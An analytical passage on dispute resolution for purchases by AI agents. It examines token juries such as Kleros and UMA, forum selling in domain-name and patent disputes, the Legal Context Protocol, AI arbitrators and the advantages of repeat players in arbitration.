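On Kleros and UMA, disputes are decided by people who buy a digital token, stake some of it and vote, rather than by a company. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a rival system, explains how Kleros works. The more tokens people stake, the likelier Kleros is to draw them as jurors. Jurors vote in secret and then reveal their votes, and the answer with the most votes wins. Jurors who voted for it share the fees and take the other jurors' stakes. Each appeal goes to a panel of twice as many jurors plus one, so a panel of 3 becomes 7, then 15, then 31.

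Suppose three jurors each stake $10 on the Portland case, and those in the majority split a $12 fee and any stake the minority loses. One juror has read the evidence and thinks the business deserves a refund, but also thinks each of the other two is 70% likely to vote for the hotel.

| How the other two vote | Chance | Juror votes for the hotel | Juror votes for the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both for the hotel | 49% | +$4 | −$10 |
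| One each way | 42% | +$11 | +$11 |
| Both for the business | 9% | −$10 | +$4 |
| Average | | +$5.68 | +$0.08 |

The juror earns $5.60 more on average by voting for the side it thinks is wrong. If the probability were 30% instead of 70%, the juror would earn $5.60 more on average by voting for the business. Who deserves to win changes the juror's expected earnings only by affecting how the others vote.

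Supporters of token juries rely on that effect. If jurors expect everybody else to vote for the truth, voting for the truth pays. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction-market design, notes that this often works because the truth is an obvious point to agree on, which economists call a Schelling point. But reading evidence takes time, and jurors are paid for agreeing whether or not they read it. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) found no study of Kleros's error rate and concluded that nobody knew whether its jurors were agreeing on the truth. Kleros had reportedly settled more than 1,000 disputes by the time of *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022).

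Token juries might follow precedent even if no rule requires it. Once a panel has ruled for the hotel, later jurors can use that ruling to predict how others will vote. A juror who thinks the ruling was wrong risks losing their stake by voting against it, which adds a financial reason to join an information cascade. Taobao avoids this financial pressure because its jurors earn the same reward whether or not they vote with the majority.

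AI jurors that ran on the same model would predict each other even more easily, and they would still collect their fees when they all made the same mistake.

### Large holders and bribes

Someone with many tokens can influence a token jury without persuading anybody. If Kleros draws each seat independently, a person with 25% of the staked tokens has about a 16% chance of filling most of the seats on a panel of 3. Appeals enlarge the panel, which reduces that chance to about 7% with 7 seats and 2% with 15. But for someone with 60% of the stake, appeals raise the chance from about 65% to 71% and then 79%.

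UMA lets everyone who has staked tokens vote, rather than drawing a jury, and weights each vote by the number of tokens behind it. *SoK* reports a passing threshold of 65%. A holder with 25% of the votes needs only 53% of the remaining votes to reach that threshold, while the opposing answer would need 87% of them. Anyone who expects the large holder to vote a certain way therefore has a strong reason to vote the same way. At the time of *SoK*, the five largest wallets had 45.6% of UMA's votes and the 13 largest had more than 65%.

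A briber might be able to buy a verdict without paying anything. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, described a bribe that the briber pays only if the bribe fails. In the Portland example, the hotel could promise $15 to any juror who votes for it and ends up in the minority. That juror would lose the $10 stake but collect the $15, gaining $5 instead of the $4 from joining the majority for the business. Voting for the hotel now earns at least as much as voting for the business, whatever the others do. If all three jurors work this out, the hotel wins 3–0 and pays no bribes.

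Jurors have to believe the briber will pay, but a program on a blockchain can hold the money and pay it automatically. The briber has to set aside more money for a larger appeal panel, $465 for 31 jurors instead of $45 for 3, but still pays nothing if the bribe works.

### The Ukraine minerals market

UMA's main test has come from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Someone proposes the answer to a question and puts up a bond, typically $750. The answer stands unless somebody challenges it in time. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposals up to the end of November 2025 and 1,604 challenges, or about 1%. A first challenge usually restarts the question, and a second sends it to token holders, whose vote in practice determines which answer counts as wrong. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction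 Market Resolution* (2026), the vote takes 48 to 96 hours, and those who vote for the wrong answer lose some of their stake.

In March 2025 Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed "Yes" as the outcome, someone else challenged it, and the token holders voted for "Yes." The price of a "Yes" bet implied a 9% chance on 24 March and 100% the next day, according to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, so a $9 bet at the earlier price paid $100.

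*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the trading volume at about $7 million, as do most accounts. The losers must have lost less than that, since the same bet can change hands many times.

Accounts of the vote differ. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* cites a report by Wu Blockchain that one holder cast 5 million tokens from three wallets, about 25% of the votes. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* identifies a holder with about 1.3 million tokens who voted "Yes." The two holders may be different people, or the smaller figure may leave out some wallets.

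*Accord* blames the result on the holder with 25%. But if the threshold was 65%, other voters must have supplied another 40% of the votes for "Yes." They may have been part of a plot, or they may have expected "Yes" to win and not wanted to lose part of their stake. The evidence doesn't show which, and none of the traders seems to have made a large profit. Either way, UMA's voters chose an answer that public evidence contradicted.

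Polymarket admitted that the result was not what its users had expected but refused to refund them, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

A later market was closer to the Portland case. Traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. Everyone could see the clothes, but people disagreed about whether the word "suit" covered them, and UMA's voters decided that it didn't. A vote of this kind can show which reading most voters expect to win, but not which one the traders had in mind when they bet.

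Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five language models to decide 259 disputed Polymarket markets, using only information from before the final vote. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA in 232 of them, or 89.6%. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs for 96% of the markets. But Wen and colleagues used UMA's results as the standard, so a model that was right when UMA was wrong would have been scored as wrong. They didn't investigate who was right in the 27 markets where DeepSeek and UMA disagreed.

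### Changes at UMA and Polymarket

UMA has since introduced a version of its system that can limit proposals to an approved list of people. This should help prevent answers from being proposed too early, which voters decided had happened in 54% of the 3,323 UMA votes that Liu and colleagues collected. But the list doesn't change how much a large token holder's vote counts.

Polymarket can also prevent disputes by clarifying a question. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications from the accounts that created the questions. In 83% of the cases that could be matched to a request for an answer, the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer. People had often bet by then, so clarifying the rules could change the value of their bets. Polymarket's administrators can also pause a question or settle it by hand. They seem to do this rarely, since the records contain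 only 17 pauses or flags and 10 administrative actions.

Liu and colleagues propose a larger change, in which a trusted reviewer could examine a disputed vote afterwards, confiscate the stakes of people who backed a false answer and use the money to compensate traders. They found that in 24 of 3,029 challenged markets, the possible gain from a false result was larger than the stake needed to control the vote. Their system would not let voters decide those markets. It wouldn't help with the suit or Portland, because it can punish false answers only when a question has one correct answer.

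### Uniform rules and an interested rule-maker

| | Who decides | Volume | Use of past rulings | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | Software, then staff | Over 60 million disputes a year | Helps eBay improve its rules and forms | eBay |
| Taobao juries | Volunteer users | 16 million cases by the end of 2018 | Helps Taobao improve its rules | Taobao, with user votes on minor rules |
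| Oversight Board | Outside experts | At most a few dozen decisions a year | Highly persuasive for the board, weaker for Meta | Meta |
| Kleros | Jurors drawn by stake | Over 1,000 disputes by 2022 | A clue to how others will vote | Token holders |
| UMA, for Polymarket | All token holders who vote | 1,604 challenges by November 2025 | A clue to how others will vote | Polymarket, for each question |

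eBay and Taobao, the two busiest systems, do not use precedent. They handle so many disputes that they can spot a recurring problem and fix it with a new rule or a clearer form. Precedent is more useful when a question is new or when no single company controls the rules.

Taobao's inexperienced jurors show that people can apply the same rule differently. None of the studies described here gave the same case to several eBay reviewers or Taobao juries, so the claim that their rulings are uniform is still mostly an inference from how the systems work.

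Relying on one rule-maker also means relying on a company with its own interests. eBay earned fees from sales that its own process could cancel. Taobao needs to keep both buyers and sellers, and Meta reviews most complaints about its own decisions. Juries and outside boards can decide individual cases in a company's place, but the company still writes most of the rules they apply.

Nobody has measured how much this affects the results. Taobao's voting data were detailed enough for Kwan and colleagues to test whether jurors favoured their own side, but covered only disputes between buyers and sellers. Testing whether juries favour Taobao would require data on its disputes with the sellers it has penalised.

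## Who chooses the forum, and what forums do to be chosen

eBay and Taobao do not compete with other forums for disputes, because complaints about sales on their sites go to their own processes. An independent arbitration service has to attract its cases, so it depends on whoever decides where a dispute goes. In disputes over internet domain names, the party that complains makes that decision. When an agent buys something, the seller may already have made it by writing an arbitration clause into the terms of sale.

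### What a forum gains by pleasing one side

Suppose sellers choose the forum and pay it $10 a case. The forum hears 1,000 disputes a year over $100 purchases and rules for the seller in 55% of them. It could attract more sellers by halving its fee, which would save them $5,000 a year at the forum's expense. Or it could start ruling for sellers in 60% of cases, which would also gain them $5,000 a year, but at the buyers' expense.

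In *Forum Selling*, Klerman and Reilly (2016) use the title phrase for anything a court or arbitration service does to attract cases. They argue that when only one side chooses the forum, forums have a reason to favour that side. The argument assumes that the chooser can pick from several forums and has some idea how each one rules, and that the other side can't refuse. It holds even if most forums are unbiased, because the cases will go to the few that want more of them.

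Competition may work better when both sides agree on a forum in their contract. A forum that favours one firm makes the deal worth less to the other, which will ask for a better price or a different forum. The two firms therefore do best with a forum that is accurate and cheap. Klerman and Reilly's example is New York, which attracted disputes over large commercial contracts by offering expert judges and efficient case management. This result assumes that both sides know how the forum rules and can bargain or refuse the deal. Klerman and Reilly think it is much less clear that consumers benefit when they accept a standard contract.

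### Domain names

Since 1999, anyone who registers a domain name has had to accept the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP). A trademark owner can use it to claim a name that someone else registered in bad faith. The owner picks a forum approved by ICANN, the body that oversees domain names. The forum then appoints one arbitrator, unless either side asks for a panel of three. All the forums apply the same policy, and some arbitrators have worked for several of them, so the UDRP is a good case for studying what happens when only one side chooses the forum.

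The law professor Michael Geist examined all 3,094 ICANN domain name decisions up to 7 July 2001 and reported in *ICANN domain name dispute process appears biased* (Geist, 2001) that trademark owners won just over 83% of cases before a single arbitrator but 60% before panels of three, where the forum has less control over who is appointed. Six people had decided 512 of the 966 single-arbitrator cases at the National Arbitration Forum (NAF, now called Forum), and owners won 94% of those 512. At least two arbitrators with a reputation for siding with registrants had received none of the 1,629 single-arbitrator cases at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO).

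A forum could therefore favour trademark owners by choosing who heard the cases, without asking any arbitrator to change a ruling. Klerman and Reilly note that NAF also publicised trademark owners' victories in ten of its eleven press releases in mid-2001.

*Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes* (Klerman, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) compared the three main forums over the UDRP's first 18 months. The figures in brackets are changes over that period, in percentage points or days.

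| Forum | Share of cases | Trademark owner won | Days to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | 60.4% (+11.4) | 80.0% (−2.7) | 56 (+19.8) |
| NAF | 32.7% (−9.3) | 81.1% (+10.0) | 38 (+2.9) |
| eResolution | 6.3% (−3.1) | 60.1% (−16.2) | 48 (−0.5) |

Klerman concludes that owners did not choose mainly for speed, since WIPO gained cases even though it was the slowest forum and was getting slower. That seems right, but the theory that owners chose forums biased in their favour doesn't fit the changes in market share very well either. NAF became ten points more favourable to owners and lost a good part of its share, while WIPO became slightly less favourable and grew. Only eResolution moved as the theory predicts. With only three forums to compare, another factor, such as WIPO's prestige, could explain much of the pattern.

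eResolution closed at the end of 2001. Geist wrote the following March that it could not compete with rivals that tended to favour trademark owners. The company itself blamed a "forum-shopping phenomenon," according to Pinsent Masons' *Domain name dispute body pulls out blaming WIPO*. ICANN gave the cause as "economic reasons." These explanations are compatible, because a forum that loses its cases also loses its income.

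### Objections to the early studies

The gap between 83% and 60% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a panel of three sits only when someone asks for it. Registrants with a good defence have more reason to request and pay for a panel of three, so these panels hear closer cases. *Success by Default*, a statistical study of UDRP cases, found that the largest factor in the outcome was how well the registrant could defend the case. Many registrants never replied to the complaint. Weak or missing defences could explain high win rates in general, but they explain the 94% win rate before NAF's six busiest arbitrators only if NAF sent those arbitrators easier cases than it sent to others.

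*Success by Default* also found that trademark owners had won all 20 of the UDRP cases that arbitrators cited most often. If owners win 80% of all cases, 20 cases picked at random would all be wins for owners only about 1% of the time, though arbitrators don't pick precedents at random. In 16 of the 20 cases the registrant had not replied, so nobody had argued the registrant's side. An undefended case can still contain a sound statement of the policy. But a precedent store for agents' disputes could also come to rely on cases where only one side argued, if sellers always replied to claims and small buyers often missed the deadline.

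The most serious challenge to the theory came from Jay Kesan and Andres Gallo, whose 2005 statistical analysis concluded that efficiency mattered more than bias in a forum's success. Klerman and Reilly replied that the system may have improved over the longer period Kesan and Gallo studied, and they suspected that the effect of long-term reputations does not show up in monthly data. They found the two sets of results hard to reconcile and called for more analysis.

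### Newer figures

*Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2026) used software to extract data from 90,153 English-language decisions published up to August 2024. It examined lawyers who repeatedly file complaints, rather than the forums' overall market shares. About 44% of the disputes involving a lawyer came from lawyers who had used only one forum, and another 48% came from lawyers who kept alternating between forums.

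Adjibi and colleagues modeled how each of 291 alternating lawyers chose a forum, using facts such as where the parties were, how long earlier cases took and how often the lawyer had recently won at each forum. For 169 of the lawyers, a higher recent win rate at a forum went with a higher chance of choosing it. Those 169 had filed 26,622 disputes. Including another 355 from lawyers who changed forums straight after a loss brings the total to 26,977, or 34% of disputes with a lawyer. The share was about the same after January 2020.

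A third is better read as an upper limit, because Adjibi and colleagues counted every dispute these lawyers filed, although past success may have decided only some of the choices. The model also uses past win rates to predict the choice, so some correlation with them is likely. A lawyer may win more often at a forum because it suits the kind of case they bring there.

Lawyers now have less to gain by shopping around. In the second quarter of 2025, trademark owners won the transfer or cancellation of 95% of disputed names at WIPO, 93% at Forum and 98% at the Czech Arbitration Court, according to GigaLaw's *2025 Q2 Domain Dispute Digest* (2025). In 2001 the gap between eResolution and its rivals was about 20 points. Nearly all the current cases may be obvious abuse, but competition may also have removed the forum that ruled differently and taught the others what trademark owners want. We can't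 separate these explanations using win rates alone, so similar rulings by competing forums are poor evidence that the forums are neutral.

Adjibi and colleagues found few direct conflicts of interest. Among the busiest arbitrators, they identified nine disputes in which the arbitrator's law firm went on to represent the trademark owner, on average three years later. The way forums assign arbitrators seems more worrying. In 2010, Geist reported in *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation* that a single arbitrator had handled nearly 10% of almost 10,000 NAF cases.

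### Judges who wanted patent cases

Some public judges in the United States have competed for cases, even though they don't earn a fee for each one. Until 2017, the owner of a patent could usually sue a company in almost any federal district where the company's products were on sale. The Eastern District of Texas, which has no major city or technology company, received 13% of the country's patent cases in 2007 and 44% in the first half of 2015. Klerman and Reilly quote the judge who built up this caseload as saying, "I sought out patent cases." They think the judges wanted prestige and business for the local economy.

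The judges attracted patent owners mainly through procedure. A company that thinks a patent claim against it is hopeless can ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. In the Eastern District, companies needed the judge's permission to ask for it in patent cases, but not in other cases. Between 2000 and mid-2015, summary judgment ended 0.8% of patent cases there and 3.7% elsewhere. More cases could therefore reach a jury, and patent owners won 72% of jury trials in the district, compared with 61% nationally.

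A patent owner could also, in effect, choose its judge. The online filing system let filers select a town, and the district published how it divided each town's cases among the judges. Under its 2009 order, every patent case filed in Marshall went to Judge Ward.

From 2008 to mid-2015, the median patent case took 833 days to reach trial in the district and 858 days elsewhere, so speed does not explain the district's popularity in those later years. Appeal courts could do little about favouritism in procedure, because they rarely review procedural decisions and most cases settle before an appeal. Arbitration leaves even more room for it, since courts hardly review arbitrators' rulings at all. A forum for agents could favour sellers without changing its rules on who should win, by setting a short deadline for buyers' evidence or sending sellers' cases to an AI model that tends to agree with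 them.

In 2017 the Supreme Court restricted where patent owners could sue. The Eastern District of Texas's share of patent cases then fell from more than 40% to about 10%, according to Patent Progress' *Forum Selling and Judge Shopping* (2020). This is strong evidence that many of the cases had been there because patent owners could choose the court. But the competition continued. In a later guest post for Fed Circuit Blog, Reilly put the share of a single judge in Waco, Texas, at 20% of the national total.

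Klerman and Reilly point out that few courts compete for cases even when the law lets them. An arbitration service that depends on fees has a stronger incentive to compete. English judges before 1799 also got part of their pay from fees, and the court of King's Bench attracted cases by making it easier for plaintiffs to win. Adam Smith thought the main effect of this competition was faster justice, but it may have both sped up cases and favored plaintiffs.

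For domain name disputes, Klerman proposes that each side strike an equal number of forums from the list. Suppose three forums rule for sellers in 45%, 55% and 65% of similar cases. The buyer would strike the 65% forum and the seller the 45% forum, leaving the 55% forum. A forum would then receive fewer cases if it leaned too far either way. This would help less if all the forums on the list already favoured the same side.

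### Reading the forum before buying

Agents could in principle check a forum before they buy. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, with Google and IBM among its founding contributors. It lets a seller publish a small file at a fixed address on its website, where any agent can find it. According to Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, the file needs only one field, a link to the seller's terms. The optional fields fall into levels:

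| Level | Main fields | Use to a buyer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic file | `terms`, `termsFormat` | Find the terms and learn whether software can read them |
| 2 | `atrHash` | Check that nobody has altered the terms |
| 3 | `acceptanceRequired` | Learn whether the seller requires acceptance |
| 4 | `disputeResolution`, `returns`, `contact`, `api` | Find the forum and the ways to file a claim or return something |

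Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* defines six parts of the `disputeResolution` field. `method` names the forum's rules, `jurisdiction` gives a place such as New York, and `contact` is where to file. `source` links to the arbitration clause, and `clauseId` is that clause's hash. `catalog` links to a list of the forum's services, which an agent can use to put together a different clause.

In the Portland case, the agent could have read the hotel's clause before booking and kept a copy. But none of these fields lists the forum's past rulings, its arbitrators or how often sellers win. The hash proves which clause the hotel published, but not whether the forum is fair. Small bookings may not have a Level 4 file, since the protocol recommends that level for complex, high-value deals. For many small payments, it suggests checking delivery before or around payment, because it treats disputes over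 them as too expensive to resolve afterwards.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* presents the protocol as a way for both parties to choose how they will resolve disputes, but the seller writes the file. A buyer's agent can draft another clause from the catalogue, but the standard doesn't require the seller to consider it. The association would also benefit if sellers included its arbitration services in their files. It plans for a neutral foundation to take over the standard.

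### What a biased forum is worth

Suppose two forums hear the same mix of disputes over $100 purchases, but one rules for sellers 55% of the time and the other 65%. Over 1,000 disputes, sellers keep $55,000 at the first forum and $65,000 at the second, so the second is worth $10 more per dispute to them.

A buyer's agent doesn't know whether a purchase will end in a dispute. It should therefore demand a discount equal to

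dispute rate × difference in the seller's chance of winning × amount at stake

At eBay's dispute rate of about 1%, the discount is 0.01 × 0.10 × $100, or 10 cents. The 0.05% and 5% limits in Stone's protocol give a plausible range:

| Share of purchases disputed | Purchases that produce 1,000 disputes | Discount on each $100 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2,000,000 | $0.005 |
| 1% | 100,000 | $0.10 |
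| 5% | 20,000 | $0.50 |

In every row the discounts add up to $10,000, which is what the seller gains from the friendlier forum. If every buyer's agent demanded the discount, the seller would have no reason to prefer a biased forum and would look for a cheap and accurate one. This calculation illustrates the argument for mutual choice. Klerman and Reilly describe a similar proposal for bankruptcy, in which a company would name its bankruptcy court while still financially healthy. Lenders could then charge more interest if that court favoured managers.

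The discount should be larger if the seller-friendly forum makes sellers careless. Suppose disputes rise from 1% to 1.5% of purchases because sellers expect to win more of them. A buyer's expected loss from failed claims rises from 55 cents to 97.5 cents per purchase, so the agent should ask for a discount of 42.5 cents instead of 10.

### Would agents compare forums?

Software might read an arbitration clause to save 10 cents if reading it cost less than that, though a person would not. It would also need to know how the forum rules. An agent would need about 370 comparable rulings from each of two forums to have an 80% chance of detecting that one rules for a given side 55% of the time and the other 65%, at the usual level of statistical confidence. A large seller could collect that many from its own disputes, but a small business would depend on published rulings or on an agent operator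 that pooled results from many customers.

An agent could instead run test disputes through the forum's AI model. Sellers could do this too, and because they write the clause that names the forum, they could test several forums on the complaints they receive most often and choose the one that suited them best.

It is easiest for an agent to accept whatever the seller has published. An agent asked only for the cheapest room in Portland will take one at $249.90 with a seller-friendly forum over the same room at $250 with a neutral forum. At a 1% dispute rate, the neutral forum is worth 25 cents on a $250 booking, so giving it up to save 10 cents is a bad deal. The buyer may have to accept the result, since PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that retailers such as Target treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

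PYMNTS also says the protocol halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. But the American Arbitration Association's launch statement describes it as an audit trail that neither slows nor blocks a deal, so any such pause would presumably come from the agent's own settings. It would do little for cheap, routine purchases, the ones where nobody reads the clause.

An experiment could measure how much weight agents give the forum by offering a shopping agent two identical rooms with different arbitration clauses, along with figures on how each forum had ruled. Researchers would then raise the price of the room with the neutral forum until the agent switched to the other. An agent that priced the forum correctly would switch at a difference of about 25 cents, while one that switched at one cent would in effect be ignoring the forum.

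Even if some agents compared forums carefully, they might not protect the rest, because the protocol allows private terms and separate prices for each customer. If 30% of buyers' agents demanded the 10-cent discount and the seller gave it only to them, the seller would still keep $7,000 of the $10,000. Agents with a mandate fixed at deployment could refuse any forum outside their list, but this would give them an advantage only if sellers wanted their business enough to agree.

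### Will cheap arbitration replace the courts?

Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, argue that automated arbitration will gradually take over much of the work of public courts. Gandall and McLaren have a commercial interest in this claim because they run Fortuna Arbitration, which sells an AI arbitrator called Arbitrus. They say Arbitrus cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000.

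Gandall and colleagues argue that, under the Federal Arbitration Act, two firms can adopt an AI arbitrator by contract without waiting for a legislature, and drop it if they dislike the results. Because arbitration companies compete, the cheapest and most predictable should win. As more of life moves onto private platforms, more disputes will fall under contracts that can send them to an AI arbitrator. Gandall and colleagues call the result the "Arbitration State."

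The UDRP partly supports them. Adjibi and colleagues estimate that a trademark owner with a lawyer spends about $4,600 on a UDRP case, while legal fees of around $100,000 are common in American lawsuits over domain names. The UDRP's forums had received 116,341 cases by August 2024. But registrants had to accept the policy to get a domain name, so the forums got those cases without persuading both sides that they were better than a court.

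By contrast, the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which needs both sides' consent, had a slow start. A low price may therefore matter less than the power to write the terms. Gandall and colleagues' price of $10,000 is low only for large disputes, since it is 40 times the cost of the room in Portland. A much cheaper service might mostly hear disputes that nobody would have taken to court, leaving the courts with as much work as before.

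Their evidence of quality comes from 100 invented disputes. They report no hallucinations, no incomplete answers and two sources that did not support the point. Finding no hallucinations in 100 disputes is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. These measures also miss other mistakes. In one sample award, Arbitrus rules against a woman seeking health cover because she failed to correct her application "despite multiple requests." Later in the same award, it says that she sent the document three days after the insurer asked for it and heard nothing more. It ends by suggesting that the insurer's refusal "may not be entirely justified."

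A forum could favour sellers without instructing its model to do so. It could test several models on old cases and keep the one whose rulings sellers liked, much as the early UDRP forums gave most of their cases to certain arbitrators. Gandall and colleagues argue that a machine cannot be partial and that any instruction to favour a company would leave a trace in its code, but here the code would show only which model the forum had picked.

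They write that they have no real answer to the problem that consumers cannot bargain with a large company over its terms, and that with Arbitrus "you just lose faster and more transparently." They also hope to let parties ask Arbitrus in advance how it would rule, and they expect companies to use this more than consumers, who are busy with their own lives. Buyers' agents could also ask such questions with little effort, but the buyers would benefit only if their agents could then get a lower price or a different forum.

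## How repeat players and operators gain influence

A forum that both sides accept willingly can still develop rules that favour one of them, because the parties decide which disputes end in a ruling. The law professor Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that this helps repeat players, such as insurance companies, against "one-shotters," such as people injured in a car accident. The essay is about American courts, but the argument requires only that the outcome of one case influences the next in a way the repeat player can predict. A private forum with a precedent store could meet that condition even if its past rulings were persuasive rather than binding.

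### Choosing which disputes become precedent

Galanter divides the result of a case into the money at stake and the effect on the rules. A one-shotter cares about the money, so it has no reason to refuse a generous settlement. A repeat player cares about its total result over many cases, so it may give up money in one case to get a better rule for the rest. It settles cases likely to produce a rule against it and fights or appeals those likely to produce a rule in its favor. Galanter therefore expected precedents to tend to favor repeat players.

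One of Galanter's examples is a series of cases between American car manufacturers and their dealers over a law on good faith. A dealer that had lost its franchise might have had a large sum at stake. The manufacturers seldom risked a significant loss in any one case, so they could keep litigating until they got an interpretation that suited them.

Galanter's figures on the US government support this less clearly. The government appealed only a tenth of the defeats it could have taken to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. But it won about 70% of its appeals, hardly more than the two-thirds that appellants won in general. It stood out more when its opponents appealed, winning 56% of those cases. The other side had chosen what to appeal in those cases, so the government's skill and its standing with the court probably mattered too.

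The effect of selective settlement is easiest to see when arbitrators are unbiased. Suppose a hotel chain faces 100 disputes over vague bookings, each worth $250. Half the buyers have strong claims, with an 80% chance of winning a refund, and the rest have weak claims, with a 20% chance. If every dispute went to a ruling, buyers would win about 50. Now suppose the chain recognises 40 of the strong claims and refunds those buyers before any ruling.

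| | Strong claims | Weak claims | All disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled with a full refund | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Ruling for the buyer | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Ruling for the chain | 2 | 40 | 42 |

The arbitrators decide each of the remaining 60 disputes as they would have anyway, but 70% of the rulings in the store now favour the chain. If later arbitrators see only the verdicts, as in the model of information cascades, the chance that the forum settles on the chain's preferred rule rises from 50% to 0.49/0.58, or 84%. Arbitrators who could read the reasons might notice that most of the losing claims were weak, but Stone's precedent store keeps only a hash of the reasons.

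Settling the 40 claims costs the chain $10,000 in refunds, compared with an expected $8,000 if they had gone to a ruling. If the tilted store of precedents lowers buyers' chances in later disputes by 10 percentage points, the chain saves an average of $25 on each one and recovers the extra $2,000 after 80 disputes. A business with only one wrong booking could never recover the extra money, and the 40 buyers have no reason to object because they got their refunds.

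Galanter also notes limits to this strategy. Only a small fraction of cases involve any disagreement about what the rule is. Employees may not follow the company's long-run interest. Some insurance staff took large claims to court when a settlement would have been better for the company, because settling would have put their careers at risk. Settlements can also become known. Lawyers for people injured in car accidents shared information about settlements, which gave them a kind of precedent value.

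Software would weaken the second of these limits, since a chain's agent has no career to protect and could apply one settlement policy to every claim. It could strengthen the third, because a company that runs agents for thousands of buyers would see many of the chain's settlements. The chain could respond by making confidentiality a condition of the refund.

### Evidence from human arbitration

*The two motifs of why the haves come out ahead*, a later assessment of Galanter's work, concludes that a large body of research supports the relative success of repeat players. Much of that research uses organisations and individuals as stand-ins for repeat players and one-shotters, so it can't easily separate the effect of repetition from that of size. Studies of arbitration can separate the two a little better by comparing companies with each other.

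Three of these studies cover cases brought by employees or consumers. *Employment Arbitration* (Amsler 1997, published under the name Bingham) covers awards from 1993 and 1994. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin 2011) covers American Arbitration Association cases from 2003 to 2007. *After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher 2015) covers the association's consumer cases from July 2009 to December 2013.

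| Study | Awards in the sample | Measure | Against one-time companies | Against repeat companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsler | 270 | Share of the claim that winning employees recovered | 48% | 11% |
| Colvin | 1,213 | Employees who won anything | 31.6% | 16.9% |
| Horton and Chandrasekher | 1,407 | Consumers who won at least $1 | 42% | 31% |

The gap appears each time, although these studies count any company with at least two cases in the data as a repeat player. Horton and Chandrasekher found that the disadvantage came almost entirely from the six companies with at least 128 cases each, including AT&T, Citibank and Discover Bank. Consumers won only 9% of their cases against those six. However, a research summary posted by the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, reports mixed evidence of a repeat-player effect in consumer arbitration.

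These figures don't show why the companies won. Colvin lists six possible explanations, which can be summarized as biased arbitrators, weaker claims against large companies, the companies' better lawyers and other resources, and their greater skill in choosing arbitrators.

If arbitrators favour companies that might appoint them again, a company should do best before an arbitrator who hears several of its cases. Colvin found some sign of this in cases against repeat employers, where employees won 12.0% of the time when the same arbitrator heard more than one case involving that employer, and 18.6% otherwise. The first group had 216 cases, so the difference amounts to about 14 wins.

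Horton and Chandrasekher at first found a similar pattern, with consumers winning 23% of cases before a familiar arbitrator and 38% of other cases. The effect disappeared once they sorted companies by how often they arbitrated. The six busiest companies accounted for 23% of awards but 64% of the repeat pairings, so those companies had produced the apparent effect of familiarity. Horton and Chandrasekher suspect that Colvin's result has the same cause. They may be right, but Colvin studied employees rather than consumers, and the same correction might not remove the effect there.

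Large companies may also face weaker claims by the time an arbitrator rules, either because they treat people better in the first place or because they settle the strong claims, as Galanter predicted. AT&T, AT&T Mobility and Sallie Mae promised consumers $7,500 if an award exceeded the company's last offer, which gave them a reason to make good offers. Horton and Chandrasekher found no clear difference in how many cases ended before an award, apart from an unusual burst of filings against AT&T Mobility. But the association recorded some settlements as withdrawals, and the number of settlements doesn't show which claims the companies settled. That matters because the tilt in the hotel example comes from settling 40 strong claims rather than 40 random ones, which would have produced no tilt.

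In 2015, Horton and Chandrasekher thought the most likely explanation was skill, including skill gained from repeated cases. Consumers' success rate against the six companies fell from 14% in 2010 to 3% in 2013. Yet Verizon and Wells Fargo, which could presumably also afford excellent lawyers, did no better than companies with a single case.

The same two researchers later analysed 4,570 consumer awards and found that the advantage was more consistent with the companies' characteristics than with experience gained in the forum, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Chanrasekhar & Horton paper examines the source of the repeat player effect*. That weakens the idea that companies win because they learn from repeated cases, but it doesn't identify which characteristic matters. Skill that a company acquired before the data began could also look like a fixed characteristic.

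Companies with such advantages might also win more often in court. The law professor Christopher Drahozal argued this in testimony published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Statement for the Record*, which says that businesses win at least as often in comparable court cases. This is a good answer to the charge that arbitration is worse than court, but it does little to reassure a small business that wants a neutral forum.

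### When only one side knows the arbitrators

The clearest evidence concerns how arbitrators are chosen. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examines 4,699 American disputes between investors and their financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The forum draws a list of potential arbitrators at random. Each side strikes some names and ranks the others, and the forum appoints the arbitrator with the best combined ranking. Arbitrators earn money only from the cases they get.

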